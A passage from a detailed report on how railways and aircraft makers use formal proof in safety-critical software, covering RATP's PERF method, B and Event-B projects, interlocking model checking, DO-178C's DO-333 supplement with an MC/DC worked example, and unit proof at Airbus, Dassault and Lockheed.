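RATP still wanted proof and decided to enable it without changing how suppliers worked. It first commissioned a toolset called Prover Certifier and gave it to two suppliers that did not use B. Ansaldo applied it to Line 3's zone controller, the trackside computer that tracks trains and calculates how far each may go. Thales applied it to signalling computers on Lines 1, 4, 8 and 12.

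From 2010 RATP did the proofs itself, using a method it called PERF, for "Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model". RATP used it for its own safety assessment, separately from the supplier's validation. The steps are as follows:

1. The supplier develops the software in its usual way and hands over the source code or the design model.
2. A translator converts this into a formal model of what the program does in each computing cycle.
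3. RATP's engineers write the safety requirements in mathematical form, together with their assumptions about the program's surroundings, such as how a train can move between two cycles.
4. The tools combine all of these into proof obligations.
5. A proof engine either proves each obligation or produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that leads to a violation.
6. The engineers examine each counterexample. It may reveal a bug in the program, but it can also come from a missing assumption or a badly written requirement.

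The proof engine combines model checking with induction, so it does not have to examine every possible history of the program. It proves that a property holds when the program starts and that each cycle preserves it, as is done for an invariant in B. The proof covers all inputs the assumptions allow.

The proof that each cycle preserves the property can fail even when the program is correct. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and increases by 2 in each cycle, and the engineer wants to prove that it never equals 7. The proof fails because a counter at 5 satisfies the property but reaches 7 in the next cycle. The real counter never reaches 5, but the property alone doesn't rule that out. The engineer can fix this by first proving that the counter is always even, which is true at the start and remains true whenever the program adds 2. Much of the skill in this kind of proof is in finding such extra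 properties.

With B, the supplier proves that the code meets the whole formal specification. PERF lets the supplier use any development method that the translator can handle, but RATP proves only the safety properties its engineers have written down, so a hazard that nobody listed goes unchecked.

RATP first used PERF on the Line 5 on-board controller and the Line 13 train control system. According to Boulanger's list, the suppliers used SCADE for both. Including Ansaldo's work on Line 3, proof was therefore applied to all the SCADE equipment in the table, even though the tenders had failed to make every supplier use a proof-based method.

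According to Bonvoisin, RATP found unsafe bugs every time it used PERF. The suppliers' validation had missed them, and RATP had them fixed before the equipment entered service. He does not say how many there were or what they could have caused. As with SACEM, a second team might have found some of them by other means, but repeated results are better evidence than the result of a single project.

The first use of PERF on a product cost about as much as conventional validation, mainly because RATP had to adapt the tools to the supplier's way of working. Later versions were much cheaper to check. Overall, RATP estimated that replacing validation tests with proof after development cut the validation workload by roughly 25%. RATP had invested in the method, however, and Bonvoisin gives no figures for hours worked to support the estimate.

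### From Roissy to New York

Siemens carried B from Line 14 to the driverless shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport, which opened in April 2007. Mentré (2014), in *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, compares the two projects using figures from Abrial, the inventor of B:

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
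| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share needing manual guidance | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Person-months of manual proof | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The shuttle had 57% more proof obligations but took about a third less manual work. The saving came from the tool proving a higher share of them automatically, since engineers on both projects completed a little over 300 manual proofs per person-month.

The size of the Roissy software is less certain than the table suggests. CLEARSY wrote the trackside software for Siemens, and its *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* reports 74,867 proofs and 236,525 lines of safety code for two types of computer. Abrial published his figures in 2006, before the line opened, so he may have been describing an earlier version.

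In New York, Siemens used B for the Canarsie line, which ter Beek and colleagues call the first full American installation of communications-based train control. In such a system, trains report their positions by radio and receive limits on how far they may go. The line also had to carry trains without the equipment. The onboard safety software alone was larger than all of Line 14's safety software.

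According to Mentré's figures for Canarsie, just over half the effort (28 of 55 person-months) went into formalising the requirements, that is, writing down precisely what the software had to do. Refinement, manual proof and functional testing took nine person-months each. Siemens concluded that the whole development cost less than a conventional one would have.

On New York's Flushing line, the proof covered the design of the whole system. CLEARSY used Event-B, an extension of B that can describe trains, equipment and operating procedures as well as software. Event-B does not produce code. CLEARSY's engineers proved that trains would not collide, exceed their speed limits or pass over unlocked switches, provided each subsystem behaved as stated. In doing so, they found assumptions about the subsystems that they then had to state explicitly and communicate to the parties involved.

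Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, say that reusing these models halved the effort on a second New York project. They name the two projects as Line 7 in 2012 and Flushing in 2014, but the 7 train runs on the Flushing line, so one of the names is probably a mistake. They say the approach was manageable because each model was only one or two pages long and ordinary engineers could write it, whereas earlier attempts to describe an entire system in one model had needed CLEARSY's best specialists.

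B is most widely used in Alstom's Urbalis 400, a standard train control product. By 2020 it ran on more than 100 metros with 1,250 km of line, about a quarter of the market for communications-based train control. Alstom reuses its B models from one metro to the next, which spreads the cost of proof over many sales. The B proofs showed only that the software matched its specification. Alstom and CLEARSY later used Event-B to check that the specified calculations protected the trains' actual positions, not just the positions recorded in the software.

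### Interlockings and configuration data

An interlocking controls signals and switches so that two trains cannot receive conflicting routes. Its rules are largely true-or-false conditions, such as whether a switch is locked or a section of track is clear, so it is well suited to model checking. Researchers published the first attempts in the 1990s, but only for small track layouts.

The difficulty was the number of possible states, which doubles with each independent true-or-false variable. With 300 of them there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, too many for any computer to visit one by one. Researchers found several ways to handle this. Induction can prove a rule without visiting every state. A rule about one junction usually depends only on nearby equipment, so the tool can ignore the rest of the station. Researchers can also split the network into smaller areas and check each separately.

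Toolmakers also hid most of the mathematics from railway engineers. Formal methods specialists build a general model once for a family of interlockings, so they no longer have to write a new specification for every station. For each one, a railway engineer enters the track layout and the table of permitted routes, and the tool generates the detailed model and the properties to check.

RATP tested this approach alongside conventional testing on Line 3bis in 2009 before relying on it elsewhere. The 2026 history by ter Beek and colleagues reports that RATP, SNCF, Alstom and Siemens now use model checking on interlockings routinely. Alstom has applied one tool, S3, to metro interlockings in Amsterdam, Lusail and Guadalajara, and SNCF has used it since 2023 on its newest generation of equipment. Customers of a rival tool, Prover iLock, include the Stockholm metro, Britain's Network Rail and Canadian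 Pacific. These lists show that the method has spread well beyond France, but they omit the number of errors found and the share of interlockings checked.

Railways also use formal methods to check configuration data, the weak point that RATP had to cover separately on Line 14. Engineers write rules about the track layout and equipment in B's mathematical language, and a tool looks for any item that breaks them. Checking 100,000 items against 1,000 rules by hand usually took more than six months, but Lecomte and colleagues say the tools do it in minutes once the rules exist. In an early trial, Siemens planted three errors in a set of data, and its tool found all three plus a real error that manual reviewers had missed.

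### How common formal methods are

No published survey gives the share of railway software that suppliers prove, and the most recent general assessments are cautious. Ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi wrote in 2025 that formal methods did not yet pervade the critical software industry, even in railways, the sector with the most success stories. In 2020, Lecomte and colleagues described industrial applications as exceptions, although their company sells such applications.

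Researchers have counted academic papers more thoroughly than products. A study cited in the 2026 history selected 328 papers from 1989 to 2020 on formal methods in railways. About half used model checking, and two-fifths dealt with interlockings. These figures measure published research, which may differ greatly from what companies use. Companies also keep some successful projects to themselves, so the published record would undercount them.

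Surveys of practitioners are more useful for explaining slow adoption. *Survey on Formal Methods and Tools in Railways* (Ferrari, ter Beek and colleagues, 2018), from an earlier European project, concluded that no single mature technology had emerged, so a company had to choose among many tools suited to different jobs. Fantechi and colleagues found that railway engineers still regarded formal methods as experimental. The tools needed expertise that most engineers lacked, and adopting them meant reorganising development and giving up much existing code. Bonvoisin is more optimistic about skills. He says that qualified people were hard to find until the mid-2000s, but that universities now teach the methods widely and specialist companies can supply experts.

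Lecomte and colleagues conclude from 25 years of selling B that companies adopt formal methods when a standard or a customer requires them, or when the methods make a task about ten times faster. Their example of a standard's influence comes from smartcards. For railways, they cite demand from RATP and New York City Transit, and the speed of checking configuration data.

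## How DO-178C lets proof replace some tests

The European railway standards rate techniques, including formal proof. DO-178C instead sets objectives. Since 2011, its supplement DO-333 has explained how developers can use proof to meet some objectives they would otherwise meet by testing.

### The chain from requirements to executable code

Engineers begin with system requirements, which include the safety requirements for the equipment. From these they write high-level requirements for the whole program, for example that it must never enter a particular error state. They then design the program's architecture and write low-level requirements for its parts, such as which outputs a function must compute from its inputs. Programmers turn the low-level requirements into source code, which a compiler translates into executable code for the aircraft's computer.

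An error can enter at any step, so the developer has to check each step's result against the previous one. Each result must do everything the previous one requires, and the developer must be able to trace every part of it back to a requirement. This tracing is hard for the learned parameters of a machine-learning system.

Developers can check requirements, design and source code through reviews, in which people read the work, or through repeatable analyses. For executable code, the 1992 version of the standard, DO-178B, provided only for testing, according to *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* by Brown, Delseny and colleagues. Testers must derive the tests from the requirements, not the code, and include both normal and abnormal inputs.

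The developer must also show that the tests were thorough. Every requirement needs at least one test. Engineers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure those tests exercised. If no test reached some part of the code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may be unnecessary.

How much of this the developer must do depends on the DAL. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, counts 66 objectives at level A under DO-178B. At the higher levels, people independent of the developers must carry out more of the checks. The coverage rules also become stricter, as Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, set out:

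| Level | Requirements that tests must cover | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | High-level and low-level | As for B, and each condition has independently affected its decision |
| B | High-level and low-level | As for C, and every decision has come out both true and false |
| C | High-level and low-level | Every statement has run |
| D | High-level only | None |

The level A rule is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC.

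### What MC/DC demands of a short function

Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift after landing, and opening them in flight could be catastrophic. Suppose a low-level requirement states that the spoilers extend exactly when the crew has armed them and either the aircraft's weight is on its wheels or the wheels are turning at more than 70 knots. A programmer might write this simplified function:

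```
function spoilers(armed, on_ground, wheel_speed)
  if armed and (on_ground or wheel_speed > 70)
  then return EXTEND
  else return RETRACT
```

The "if" line is a decision with three conditions. At levels B and C, two tests would cover the function, one ending in EXTEND and the other in RETRACT. Both tests could have the aircraft on the ground and differ only in whether the spoilers were armed. They would then pass even if the programmer had left out everything after "armed".

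MC/DC rules out that mistake. For each condition, the tests must include a pair in which that condition changes, the others stay the same and the result changes. These four tests are enough:

| Test | Armed | On ground | Wheel speed (knots) | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 20 | EXTEND |
| 2 | No | Yes | 20 | RETRACT |
| 3 | Yes | No | 20 | RETRACT |
| 4 | Yes | No | 120 | EXTEND |

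Tests 1 and 2 show the effect of arming, tests 1 and 3 the effect of weight on the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 the effect of wheel speed.

MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* separate conditions, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For the spoilers, that is four tests instead of eight, but the gap grows with each added condition. Hayhurst and colleagues report about 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five avionics units from 1995. Four-fifths had a single condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. Trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

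Even so, many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant in a survey described in Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*.

MC/DC can also miss simple errors. If the programmer had typed 100 instead of 70, all four tests would still pass, because 20 is below both numbers and 120 is above both. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore recommend testing just below, at and just above any threshold, although MC/DC does not require it.

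### What a proof establishes instead

To prove the function correct, an engineer first writes its low-level requirement as a contract. The precondition restricts the inputs, and the postcondition specifies the result:

```
PRECONDITION
  0 ≤ wheel_speed ≤ 250

POSTCONDITION
  not armed                               : RETRACT
  armed, on_ground                        : EXTEND
  armed, not on_ground, wheel_speed > 70  : EXTEND
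  armed, not on_ground, wheel_speed ≤ 70  : RETRACT
```

The prover checks both paths through the code. On the "then" path, the spoilers are armed, and either the aircraft is on the ground or the wheel speed is above 70. Only the second and third lines of the postcondition can apply, and both require EXTEND. On the "else" path, either the spoilers are not armed, so the first line applies, or they are armed but the other two conditions are false, so the last line applies. Both lines require RETRACT. The function therefore meets its contract for every permitted input.

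The proof would also expose the mistyped threshold. With 100 in the code, an armed aircraft that had bounced off the runway with its wheels turning at 80 knots would get RETRACT from the "else" path. The contract requires EXTEND, so the proof would fail. A proof would not reveal an error if the contract's threshold of 70 was itself wrong.

Suppose the speed sensor returns 999 when it fails. The function would treat 999 as a high speed and could extend armed spoilers in flight. Because the precondition excludes that value, the prover must also show that code calling the function never passes it 999.

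SPARK is a subset of the Ada programming language designed for proof. Its prover examines each function separately, relying only on the contracts of any other functions it calls. According to AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, this lets the method scale to large programs. It also lets a team prove some functions and test others.

### Why DO-178B gave proof little credit

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible "alternative method". A developer who wanted credit for a proof had to persuade the authority that it was good enough, and there was no agreed way to do so. Many of the objectives referred explicitly to tests, so even a complete proof did not meet them as written. Structural coverage was another obstacle, because it measures which code has run and a proof does not run the code. A developer who had proved the spoiler function might still have had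 to run the four tests.

Users of the standard complained to RTCA and EUROCAE. One wrote that "there is no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project" and noted that IEC 61508 already recognised formal proofs. This user wanted the aviation standard only to explain how to deal with such proofs when a project used them, not to recommend them. Joyce, who took part in the revision, quotes the submission.

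The committee revising DO-178B first met in March 2005 and set up a subgroup on formal methods. Its members included people from Airbus, Dassault Aviation, Rockwell Collins, tool companies, NASA and the American and European authorities. Joyce suggests several likely reasons for creating the subgroup. Airbus had obtained credit for proof on the A380, but apparently with some difficulty. Engineers were increasingly uneasy about the limits of testing as software became more complex, and other industries had used formal methods successfully.

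Companies were already using proof when the committee began to write rules for it, and some helped write them. Their problem was that they couldn't be sure an authority would accept the result. The committee approved the supplement in 2010, and RTCA's published version is dated 13 December 2011. The FAA recognised it in July 2013 in *AC 20-115C*, its guidance on airborne software.

### The conditions in DO-333

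The supplement follows the structure of the main standard almost paragraph by paragraph. A developer can use formal methods for a few objectives or for most of them. *Formal Methods in Aerospace*, a presentation by Wiels, a member of the subgroup, lists reviews, tests of compliance with requirements and tests of robustness to abnormal inputs among the things that formal analysis might replace. The list does not include tests on the target computer.

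A developer who uses proof must still show that the executable code meets its requirements and copes with abnormal inputs. Proof changes how the developer shows that the verification was thorough, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains.

The developer must show that the method meets DO-333's definition, including soundness, and must state and justify every assumption.

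Somebody then has to check that the formal version of a requirement is a "conservative representation" of the original, meaning that anything proved about the formal version is also true of the original. Joyce gives the example of an engineer who models a power supply controlled by three inputs but leaves one out for simplicity. The model may then imply that the power stays off until a particular input arrives, although in the real system the omitted input could also turn it on. A valid proof about the model could therefore reach a conclusion that is false for the equipment.

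In 2011 Joyce thought it was unclear what evidence would convince an authority that a method was sound or that a model was conservative. He attributed this to the subgroup's wish to accommodate many methods, including future ones. The supplement therefore left applicants with some of the uncertainty that users had complained about.

### The four activities that replace structural coverage

Structural coverage helps engineers find missing tests, missing requirements and code that should not be there. A developer who replaces tests with proof has to look for the same problems in other ways, and DO-333 sets out four activities for doing so.

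The developer has to show that a proof covers every requirement and that its assumptions are justified. For the spoilers, engineers would need to show that the wheel speed passed to the function stays between 0 and 250. They could do this with a proof about the calling code, or by testing or reviewing that code.

They must also check that the requirements are complete, with an output specified for every combination of inputs and conditions specified for every output. A tool can confirm that the four lines of the spoiler contract cover all permitted inputs without overlapping. If the engineer had left out the last line, the contract would allow either result for an armed aircraft in the air at low wheel speed, and a program that extended the spoilers in that state would pass the proof. The tool would find that gap, but it would not find a rule nobody had thought of, such as retracting the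 spoilers when the pilot applies full power to abandon a landing. In the 2010 draft that Brown and colleagues describe, a developer who could not demonstrate completeness had to go back to structural coverage analysis.

The developer then looks for unintended dataflow, meaning any connection between inputs and outputs that the requirements don't call for. For example, if the spoiler function also changed a setting in the braking system, it would still meet its postcondition, which concerns only the spoilers. To catch this, the developer lists the data the function may read and change, and a tool compares the list with the code.

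Lastly, the developer must find extraneous code, meaning code that no requirement calls for. Some of it can never run. If the spoiler function contained an instruction that ran only when the wheel speed was both above 70 and below 60, a prover would accept it, because no input could reach it and cause a violation, but testers would notice that it had never run.

DO-333 requires a review or a non-formal analysis for this last activity. Moy and Ledinot explain that a formal tool would either miss some extraneous code or raise too many false alarms to be usable. The standard does not allow a tool that misses some, because it would be unsound. The other three activities reduce the work, since they should already have exposed any unwanted code that can run and affect the results, but people still have to read the program to find the rest.

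Joyce was less confident about this part of the supplement. He wrote that finding unintended functions was not a common use of formal methods, and that some subgroup members saw no practical way to do it with existing tools. Without a replacement for structural coverage, a developer might have to do almost as much testing as before.

The subgroup also concluded that developers could practically establish a component's coverage by proof or by testing, but not by a mixture of the two. A developer who proved nine-tenths of a component's requirements and tested the rest could therefore lose much of the saving. Developers can avoid this by dividing the program in advance into components to prove and components to test, as AdaCore recommends.

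### The gap between source code and executable code

Testers run the executable code, so their tests can reveal compiler errors as well as programming errors. A proof about the source code can't reveal compiler errors, so DO-333 adds an objective called property preservation, which requires the developer to show that the properties proved for the source code still hold after compilation. AdaCore calls this "an open topic" and describes more than one approach.

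Engineers can analyse how the compiler translates each kind of statement. Developers already do part of this work at level A, where they must verify any executable code that they cannot trace directly to the source. They can simplify this by banning hard-to-trace language features and choosing compiler settings that preserve the program's structure. But AdaCore notes that for a proof they must also consider how the traceable code behaves.

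Another approach uses integration tests, which the developer has to run anyway. SPARK contracts are executable, so the compiler can build them into the program as checks. The developer first runs the tests with the checks switched on. If a compiler error changed a function's result, that function's contract should fail. The developer then runs the tests again without the checks and compares the outputs, to confirm that the checks did not change anything else. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, argues that the checks would reveal a compiler error "with very high probability".

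The tests support a weaker claim than the proof does, because they try only some inputs and could miss a compiler error that affected the function and its contract in the same way. But they only have to catch errors introduced by the compiler, not the programmer, and the compiler has also been used on many other programs.

Moy doubted that anyone could reasonably show that a compiler preserves a program's meaning in every case. But CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that its translation from C to assembly code does this.

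Analysing the executable code directly would avoid the problem. Airbus already uses tools that do this to calculate the longest time a program can take and the most memory its stack can use. Proving what the program computes is harder at this level, because the compiler has replaced named variables and structured statements with machine instructions. *Using Formal Proof to meet Executable Object Code and Coverage Objectives* (O'Halloran and Tudor, 2017) describes a proof of concept, aimed at unmanned vehicles, for automating such proofs.

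### Qualifying the tools

DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, covers tool qualification. Developers must qualify a tool if it replaces or reduces some work and nobody checks its output. Engineers could avoid qualifying a prover by checking every proof by hand, but they would lose most of the benefit of using it.

DO-330 has five tool qualification levels. The strictest, TQL-1, applies to a tool that could insert an error into level A software, such as a code generator whose output nobody verifies. The least strict, TQL-5, applies to a tool that could only fail to detect an error. Tools that check finished code therefore have less strict requirements to meet than tools that write it. AdaCore assumes TQL-5 for its SPARK prover when the tool checks dataflow.

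A tool is qualified only for one project and one claimed use. A supplier can sell a tool as "qualifiable", with supporting evidence, but each developer has to complete the qualification for its own project. AdaCore points out that success on one project makes success on the next more likely but does not guarantee it. The cost therefore recurs with each project, and it is harder to justify for a company that plans to prove only a small amount of code.

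Few developers had qualified a formal methods tool when DO-333 appeared. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a study that Rockwell Collins conducted from 2014 to 2016. NASA commissioned the study, with the FAA's encouragement, to find out whether qualifying such tools was feasible.

### Permission to use proof, with no obligation

DO-333 permits proof but does not require it. It applies only to developers who want to use formal analysis as certification evidence in place of other verification. DO-178C is also optional in the United States and Europe, but the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) requires developers who choose DO-178C to follow all the parts that apply.

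The supplement makes proof more attractive by giving developers a recognised way to replace tests, but it gives them no reason to adopt proof if they expect testing to be cheaper. It also gives a company with proved software no advantage in certification over a competitor with tested software at the same DAL, since both receive the same approval. The incentive has to come from savings, such as those Airbus reported from its unit proofs, or from avoiding errors.

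Early use of DO-333 was limited. Moy, who manages the SPARK product at AdaCore, wrote in February 2017 that no avionics certification project had yet acknowledged using it. Companies need not publish how they certify their software, so some may have used it without saying so. Moy attributed the limited use to a lack of general consensus about how to apply the supplement. AdaCore had worked out a detailed process for SPARK and discussed it with the FAA and EASA, and he said both agencies now looked favourably on applicants using such methods.

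NASA had expected developers to need more help, so in 2012 it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce worked examples for applicants and authorities. The resulting *DO-333 Case Studies* applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system. The examples show what evidence each method can produce, but they are not a complete certification.

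## What aircraft makers proved, and what it saved

To reduce costs, Airbus began replacing unit tests with proofs in 2002, nine years before DO-333 appeared. In a keynote talk, Airbus (2004) reported that on-board software had grown roughly five-hundredfold between the first A300 and the A330 and A340. *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues, 1999) had already argued that tests were becoming a less cost-effective way to meet DO-178B.

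### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus first used proof for one critical application on the A380 and changed only the design phase and unit verification, according to Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris (2006), *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*. It later used unit proof for parts of the software on the A400M military transport and the A350.

In the older process, designers wrote the low-level requirements in informal pseudo-code. Testers then worked out by hand which inputs to try and which outputs to expect. With unit proof, an engineer writes each function's requirements as a formal contract during detailed design, including the data the function may read and change. A programmer writes the function in C. An engineer then gives the contract and the code to Caveat, a tool from the French research organisation CEA. Caveat extracts the code's data and control flows, which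 the engineer compares with the design. Caveat then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract.

Caveat works backwards from the result. Suppose a function contains these two lines, and its contract requires *y* to be greater than 10 at the end:

```
x := a + 1
y := 2 * x
```

For *y* to exceed 10, *x* must exceed 5 before the second line runs, so *a* must exceed 4 before the first. The tool must then prove that the precondition guarantees this. If the precondition allows *a* to be 3, the proof fails. By 2010, Caveat completed 96% of this work automatically and engineers guided the rest, according to *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017).

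Caveat examines one function at a time and uses stand-ins for any other functions that function calls. It can therefore miss a mismatch between two functions, for example if one supplies a speed in knots and the other treats it as metres per second. Airbus still runs integration tests to find such errors and to cover timing, the hardware and the high-level requirements, which Airbus writes informally.

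Another reason to keep testing is that it exposes hardware faults, which proofs about source code would not find. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues point out in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus often develops a new flight control computer and its software together, almost from scratch, so running large numbers of software tests also tests the new computer.

### How Airbus got credit under DO-178B

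To get unit proof accepted as an alternative method, Airbus first had to qualify Caveat as a verification tool. Engineers defined a representative set of cases and checked that Caveat gave the expected answer for each.

Coverage was harder, because a proof gives assurance only about behaviour that some property describes. Souyris and colleagues report that Airbus used proof and review to show that each function's set of properties was complete. DO-333 later made completeness one of its four alternatives to structural coverage.

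Caveat's proofs also rested on assumptions that engineers had to check separately. One was that different names in the program did not refer to the same memory. If a function stores 1 under one name and then 2 under another, the first still holds 1 only if the two names refer to different memory. Airbus restricted how programmers could write C and reviewed the code for such overlaps. Another assumption was that the program had no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array.

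### Analyses that did not replace tests

Airbus uses several other formal tools, which accounts of its work sometimes group with unit proof. Moy, Ledinot and their co-authors, who include an Airbus certification expert, say the company does not regard these other tools as alternatives to testing. The table shows how Airbus was using each kind of analysis by 2018.

| What the analysis establishes | Tool | Replaced tests? | Used for certification credit? |
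|---|---|---|---|
| A function meets its contract | Caveat, then Frama-C | Yes, unit tests | Yes |
| Longest time a task can take | aiT | No | Yes |
| Most stack memory a task can use | StackAnalyzer | No | Yes |
| No run-time errors | Astrée | No | None reported |
| Rounding errors stay small | Fluctuat | No | None reported |

A tool can earn certification credit without replacing any tests, because developers meet some DO-178B objectives by review or analysis. For example, the aiT tool uses a model of the processor to calculate an upper limit on a task's running time. If the task has to finish within 10 milliseconds and the calculated limit is 8, it will always finish in time. If the calculated limit is 11, the task may still be fast enough, because aiT overestimates.

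Astrée is the least clear case. Airbus had previously looked for run-time errors with coding rules, reviews and tests, so a complete proof could in principle make some of those tests unnecessary. Astrée could analyse programs of 500,000 lines within an industrial schedule. But every false alarm takes an engineer's time, and Souyris and Delmas, two Airbus engineers, wrote in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that even a small number "must be reduced down to zero". Airbus was still validating the tool in 2009, but by 2018 its engineers used it on control programs before certification.

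Astrée supports unit proof mainly by checking the assumptions behind the contract proofs. It can show that a program has no overflows and that pointers do not overlap.

### What unit proof saved

Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra work of checking the compiled code. Much of the saving came in maintenance, because engineers could rerun the proofs automatically after a change. They give no figures for hours or money.

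Five years later, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, most of them at Airbus, were less positive in *Formalise to automate*. They put verification at about 70% of development costs and said that formal techniques had so far had a limited effect on efficiency. Most designs were still informal, so engineers had to prepare each tool's inputs by hand, and the tools did not work well together. The two accounts are compatible, because proof could be cheaper than testing for the functions it covered but still save the company little if it covered few functions.

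Airbus responded with a new process, New Ways of Working, that was meant to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Designers write every function's requirements in a formal language, and a compiler turns them into input for either a prover or a test, so engineers can prove one function and test another without rewriting them. They either prove a function completely or test it to the structural coverage its DAL requires, which avoids the difficulty of combining partial proof with partial testing. The process also uses CompCert, the proved C compiler, so that engineers no longer have to trace compiled code back to its source at level A.

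The change also required a new prover, because Caveat had become obsolete by 2010. Airbus and CEA chose Frama-C, a newer CEA platform, and wanted it to beat Caveat's 96%. In the first trials in 2011, it proved fewer than half of the obligations automatically. CEA's researchers worked through the failures one module at a time, and by 2016 Frama-C could automatically prove at least 90% of the obligations in every module of the trial set. Airbus deployed it to its development teams in 2017. The replacement took about seven years, a serious commitment for any company that must maintain proved software for as long as an aircraft flies.

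*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest figures, taken after two years of using the method on three new products. Developers had proved 98.5% of the products' 3,315 C functions. About a tenth of the functions needed an engineer to supply a loop invariant, a property that stays true each time a loop repeats, and only 75 needed an engineer to complete a proof interactively.

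Developers still had to unit-test the remaining 50 or so C functions and 230 routines in assembly language, which the prover could not handle. Together, these made up roughly 8% of all the routines. Some of these C functions used linked lists, in which each item in memory points to the next.

The savings are less certain than the coverage. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues had no definite productivity measurements, though they were "very confident" of a 50% gain on design and unit verification for the two projects then using the process. They admitted that they had not reached the 75% target. The 2019 presentation reports that the projects kept to their schedules and that Airbus was seeing the benefits it expected, but it gives no cost. About 60 developers also took a 12-day course each, which adds up to about 720 working days, not counting support from specialists. Airbus has made the process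 mandatory for all new avionics it develops itself. This is better evidence of value than the 50% forecast, because Airbus would bear the cost of being wrong.

### Dassault's robustness analysis

Dassault Aviation has used formal verification experimentally since 2004 on flight control software for its Falcon business jets. Airbus proves that functions do what their contracts require, whereas Dassault checks robustness, or whether the software keeps working correctly when its inputs are abnormal. Its engineers draw the control software as a graphical model, and a tool generates the C code. The units they analyse average about 50,000 lines.

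The model contains a few hundred assertions, which are conditions that must always hold for the software to work. About 90% of the typical ones require a value to stay within a range. Engineers represent abnormal inputs by widening the ranges of the input variables, and the tool then calculates the range of each later value. For example, if an input lies between −30 and 30 and the program doubles it, the result lies between −60 and 60, which is safe for a library function that accepts anything from −90 to 90.

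Ranges alone are sometimes too crude. If *x* lies between 0 and 10, a tool that tracks only ranges gives the range of *x* − *x* as −10 to 10, although the answer is always 0. At Dassault, abstract interpretation of this general kind proved about 85% of the assertions, and deductive proof handled the rest. Both methods ran in Frama-C.

An analysis expert, working with an expert on the model, needed about a person-month to set up the analysis. Most of the difficulty was in finding extra assertions about the library functions that do heavy numerical work. After that, the engineers who normally verify the model could rerun the analysis themselves until the algorithms changed substantially.

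Moy and Ledinot estimate that the analysis saves roughly a person-month per software release. Setting it up cancels out that saving on the first release, so Dassault benefits only by repeating the analysis on later ones. The time saved is time that engineers had spent arguing by hand that internal assertions could not fail. They worked this way because Dassault had found that tests for broken assertions would be costly and inconclusive. Dassault therefore never had the robustness tests that the project is often said to have replaced.

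### SPARK on the C-130J

Lockheed wanted to certify its C-130J military transport for civil use as well. It wrote about 80% of the mission computer's core software in SPARK, the subset of Ada designed for proof. The company reported saving 80% of its expected budget for MC/DC testing, the level A coverage requirement.

But proof did not produce this saving. Chapman explains in *Industrial Experience with SPARK* that Lockheed had used only SPARK's basic flow analysis before the MC/DC testing. Flow analysis follows how information moves through a program and can find mistakes such as reading a variable before giving it a value. Engineers once spent about 30 person-days on a test rig trying to find an error of this kind and failed, but the SPARK tool revealed it with about an hour's work.

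Lockheed still did the MC/DC tests. They cost less because, by the time the code was tested, it reportedly had less than a tenth of the faults normal for safety-critical software. Chapman worked for the company that sold SPARK, but he gives part of the credit to other things, including Lockheed's mature development process. Lockheed had also written its requirements as formal tables, from which it could generate test cases. The 80% saving is measured against a forecast, so it depends on how accurate the forecast was.

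The Royal Air Force, the lead military customer, required extra checks, notably static analysis. According to Moy, BAE Systems has since used SPARK to prove critical properties of the software during maintenance. The demand for extra analysis here came from a buyer, as it had with RATP, and not from the civil standard.

### NASA's worked examples

In case studies that NASA commissioned, Boeing and Rockwell Collins applied DO-333 to a flight guidance system. The system compares an aircraft's actual flight with the intended one and calculates steering commands. It has two channels, so that one can take over from the other.

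Rockwell Collins staff, who wrote the report, used a different method for each part. Coggle's *Formal Methods*, an anonymous diagram that appears to summarise their work, gives the division as follows:

| Part of the system | Method | What the method checked |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronisation of the two channels | Theorem proving | High-level requirements |
| Logic for switching modes in one channel | Model checking | Low-level requirements |
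| Code that calculates the commands | Abstract interpretation | Source code |

The mode logic has a limited number of states, which makes it suitable for model checking. The command calculations use numbers with a huge range of possible values, so abstract interpretation is a better way to rule out run-time errors.

Cofer and Miller conclude in *DO-333 Certification Case Studies* (2014) that the techniques have different strengths and weaknesses and suit different objectives. A company considering proof is therefore unlikely to need only one tool, and may have to learn, support and qualify several. The studies do not show whether that would be cheaper than testing.

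### Adoption beyond Airbus

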